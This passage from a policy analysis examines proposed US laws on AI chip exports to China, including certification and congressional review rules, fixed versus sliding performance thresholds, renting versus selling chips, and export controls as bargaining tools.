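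For chips below the threshold, the Senate bill would still have BIS judge sales by purpose, but would make approval harder. At least 30 days before approving a sale, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the buyer's name and a set of certifications. Among other things, it would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, and that the sale would not harm America's lead in installed computing power.

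If Estevez is right that nobody can verify use inside China, no official could honestly sign the first of these. Either the requirement would act as a ban on all covered chips, or officials would sign it as a formality. The New Matrix approval gives some reason to expect that they would sign. But the committees would at least see the buyer's name a month in advance, and a staff member who read Chinese could look up who owns the company.

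The House version gives Congress more formal power. Mast's amendment of June 2026 would stop a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days, whereas the Senate bill provides only for the waiting period. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Presidents rarely sign a resolution against their own administration's decision. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, and when it voted in 2019 to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

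### Who could move the line

BIS can now change a threshold overnight, as it did in January 2026. Under the Senate bill, it could not change the bill's thresholds until 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. It would then have to consult the two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote in the Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments sit. The administration would also have to judge that the change would not harm national security. BIS could still set stricter limits than the bill's at any time under its own rules.

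The bill also fixes the definition of TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026. This would prevent BIS from loosening the limit by redefining the unit, but also from correcting the unit's faults, such as giving no credit for calculating with very short numbers.

Two years is a long time to leave such a threshold unchanged. If the strategy came out in mid-2027, BIS could first change the threshold in mid-2029. At the recent pace of improvement, 21,000 would by then be about 8 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip. Estevez's companies would know exactly what the threshold was, but it would bear little relation to the products they sold.

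Requiring four departments to agree would make sudden reversals less likely, but it would offer less protection against a president who wanted to sell, because all four answer to the president.

### The defence bill

Congress is passing the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own bill on 16 June, and the House passed one on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). By mid-July, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were due to be added to the Senate's version (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Senate then postponed the whole bill until after the November elections.

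Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose approval the chip bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that he first signalled support on 3 December. Later that day the committee questioned Huang on live television. In the same week, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Banks said, citing a poll, that over 60 percent of Americans oppose sending China the best chips. In the poll, 57 percent favoured strictly limiting such sales and 36 percent opposed it. The poll's 64 percent figure comes from a separate question about whether trade policy should put military advantage or sales first.

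The negotiated text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and that the House could vote on it that week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that the text includes all three chip bills and that the House Rules Committee was to take it up on 9 December. Both chambers and the president still have to approve it.

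The deal seems softer than the Senate's April bill in one important way. Faisal, writing a few days before the text appeared, describes a bar on B200-class chips for "at least 18 months", whereas the April bill had no end date. Faisal also mentions a 30-day window for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips, and new language against remote access. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, about three and a half years after the first B200s shipped. If Washington released the B200 then, it would be treating it much as it treated the H200, and the firm threshold would only have delayed sales.

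### A limit that moves

Some would prefer a waiting period from the start. Under a sliding scale, China could always buy chips that are a set number of years behind the best, so the limit would rise with the technology. If chips double in speed every 19 months, the limit is

limit = TPP of the best chip × 2^(−lag in months ÷ 19).

A two-year lag sets the threshold at 42 percent of the best chip's performance, and a three-year lag sets it at 27 percent. Officials would not have to guess when the old figure was out of date, and a formula in the law would leave lobbyists little to argue over. Exporters could still sell their older designs. Huang made a similar argument in December, saying that China should have access to earlier generations of technology, according to Techkoll.

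A Chinese company could, however, make up for chips with 42 percent of the speed by buying 2.4 times as many, though it would use more electricity and lose some efficiency. A sliding scale therefore maintains the gap in total computing power only if it comes with a limit on quantity. If Chinese companies could buy half as many chips as American companies, each with 42 percent of the speed, they would add 21 percent as much computing power each year. By Epoch AI's figures for output since 2022, China has about 14 percent as much computing power as the United States, so even this capped scale would narrow the American lead.

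Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the opposite objection, that any such threshold is too generous. Lawfare reports that he argued after the January rule that its safeguards would not stop China's AI industry from closing the gap or its military from using the chips, and that the only sensible policy is to export no AI chips to China. That would be the simplest threshold, but it would run into the problem of gaming cards, which are very fast, cheap and sold almost everywhere.

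### Sales that keep China dependent

Huang defends selling mainly on strategic grounds. He told the committee that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and Techkoll reports his view that China should get older chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. The administration has used the same reasoning for its licences. Market figures lend this some support. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI server chips fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, according to Mills, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent.

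China's dependence on Nvidia is useful to Washington only if a cut-off would hurt. The chips China already has would keep working for years without Nvidia's help, so a cut-off would slow the growth of China's computing power without reducing what it has. Software creates a stronger dependence than the chips themselves, because Chinese engineers who have written everything for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's.

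The argument for keeping China dependent might have been right in 2022, but the policy needs Beijing's agreement, and in 2026 Beijing mostly refused. H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call, and by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal.

In The Cipher Brief, Rasser grants that a technologically independent China carries a greater risk of "strategic surprise", because outsiders would see less of what it was doing. But Rasser thinks that keeping China dependent forever "isn't realistic", given decades of Chinese industrial policy, and that the controls can only buy time. Sanders likewise expects China to build its own AI chip industry eventually, whatever Washington allows companies to sell it.

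The Senate bill would require the administration to determine, in its AI strategy, whether China would stop or reduce its own chipmaking efforts if its companies could buy American chips. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it would not, though China might have responded differently if the United States had offered B200s.

### Renting instead of selling

Renting out chips answers part of Estevez's objection, because the owner can monitor how the customer uses them and cut off access. For instance, traffic between the chips can show whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. If a Chinese company bought 10,000 H200s with a four-year life, and evidence emerged after one year that it worked for the army, it could still use the chips for three more years. The owner of rented chips could end the company's access the same day.

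Renting chips also keeps the money and the hardware outside China. But the customer gets the trained model, which is usually why it rented the chips, and the owner cannot take that back. The owner also cannot tell from network traffic whether a model will be used to write advertisements or plan air strikes. For Washington, renting a chip to a Chinese company is safer than selling it one, but refusing both does more to limit China's computing power.

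The proposed exemption for trusted companies would make it easier for American firms to put chips in Southeast Asia, where most of the renting happens, provided they know who their customers are. But the negotiated bill text reportedly makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent those chips.

### Controls as something to trade

A president who can relax an export control can trade that for concessions, as Trump reportedly did by allowing H20 sales in exchange for Chinese minerals. China's hold over such minerals is a good reason to keep something to bargain with. A law barring the sales would prevent the president from offering them.

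Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, sees this as the problem. Roll Call reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Warren argued that Congress should set the policy. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had imposed the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

Relaxing an export control in exchange for concessions has drawbacks beyond the terms of the deal. Chinese companies that expect the next summit to give them access to a better chip will wait for it, as they did in 2025. Allies that gave up their own sales on security grounds may question that decision. A law can also help in negotiations, because a president barred by Congress from allowing B200 sales can refuse China's request for them without seeming hostile. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still let the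 president offer H200 sales, subject to the waiting period and the certifications, but the offer may not win much from Beijing, which has been turning H200s away.

### Civilian buyers

Most Chinese buyers of AI chips are civilian, and a ban on all sales above a performance threshold applies to them too, even to a cancer laboratory. If one in 50 of the barred chips would have been used for military work, the ban withholds 49 civilian chips for each military one. The Chinese government objects more broadly that such measures would disrupt the global chip industry and its supply chains.

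Most civilian users lose less than that ratio implies. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs few chips, and slower ones will do. It can buy Huawei's chips, rent computing power, or run a model that someone else has trained. Companies training the largest models suffer most because they need thousands of the fastest chips in one place, and they are the intended target of a threshold meant to limit China's total computing power. University researchers are too small to affect the balance of power, but their experiments can need the same hardware as a commercial laboratory's, and neither the Senate bill nor Mast's exempts them.
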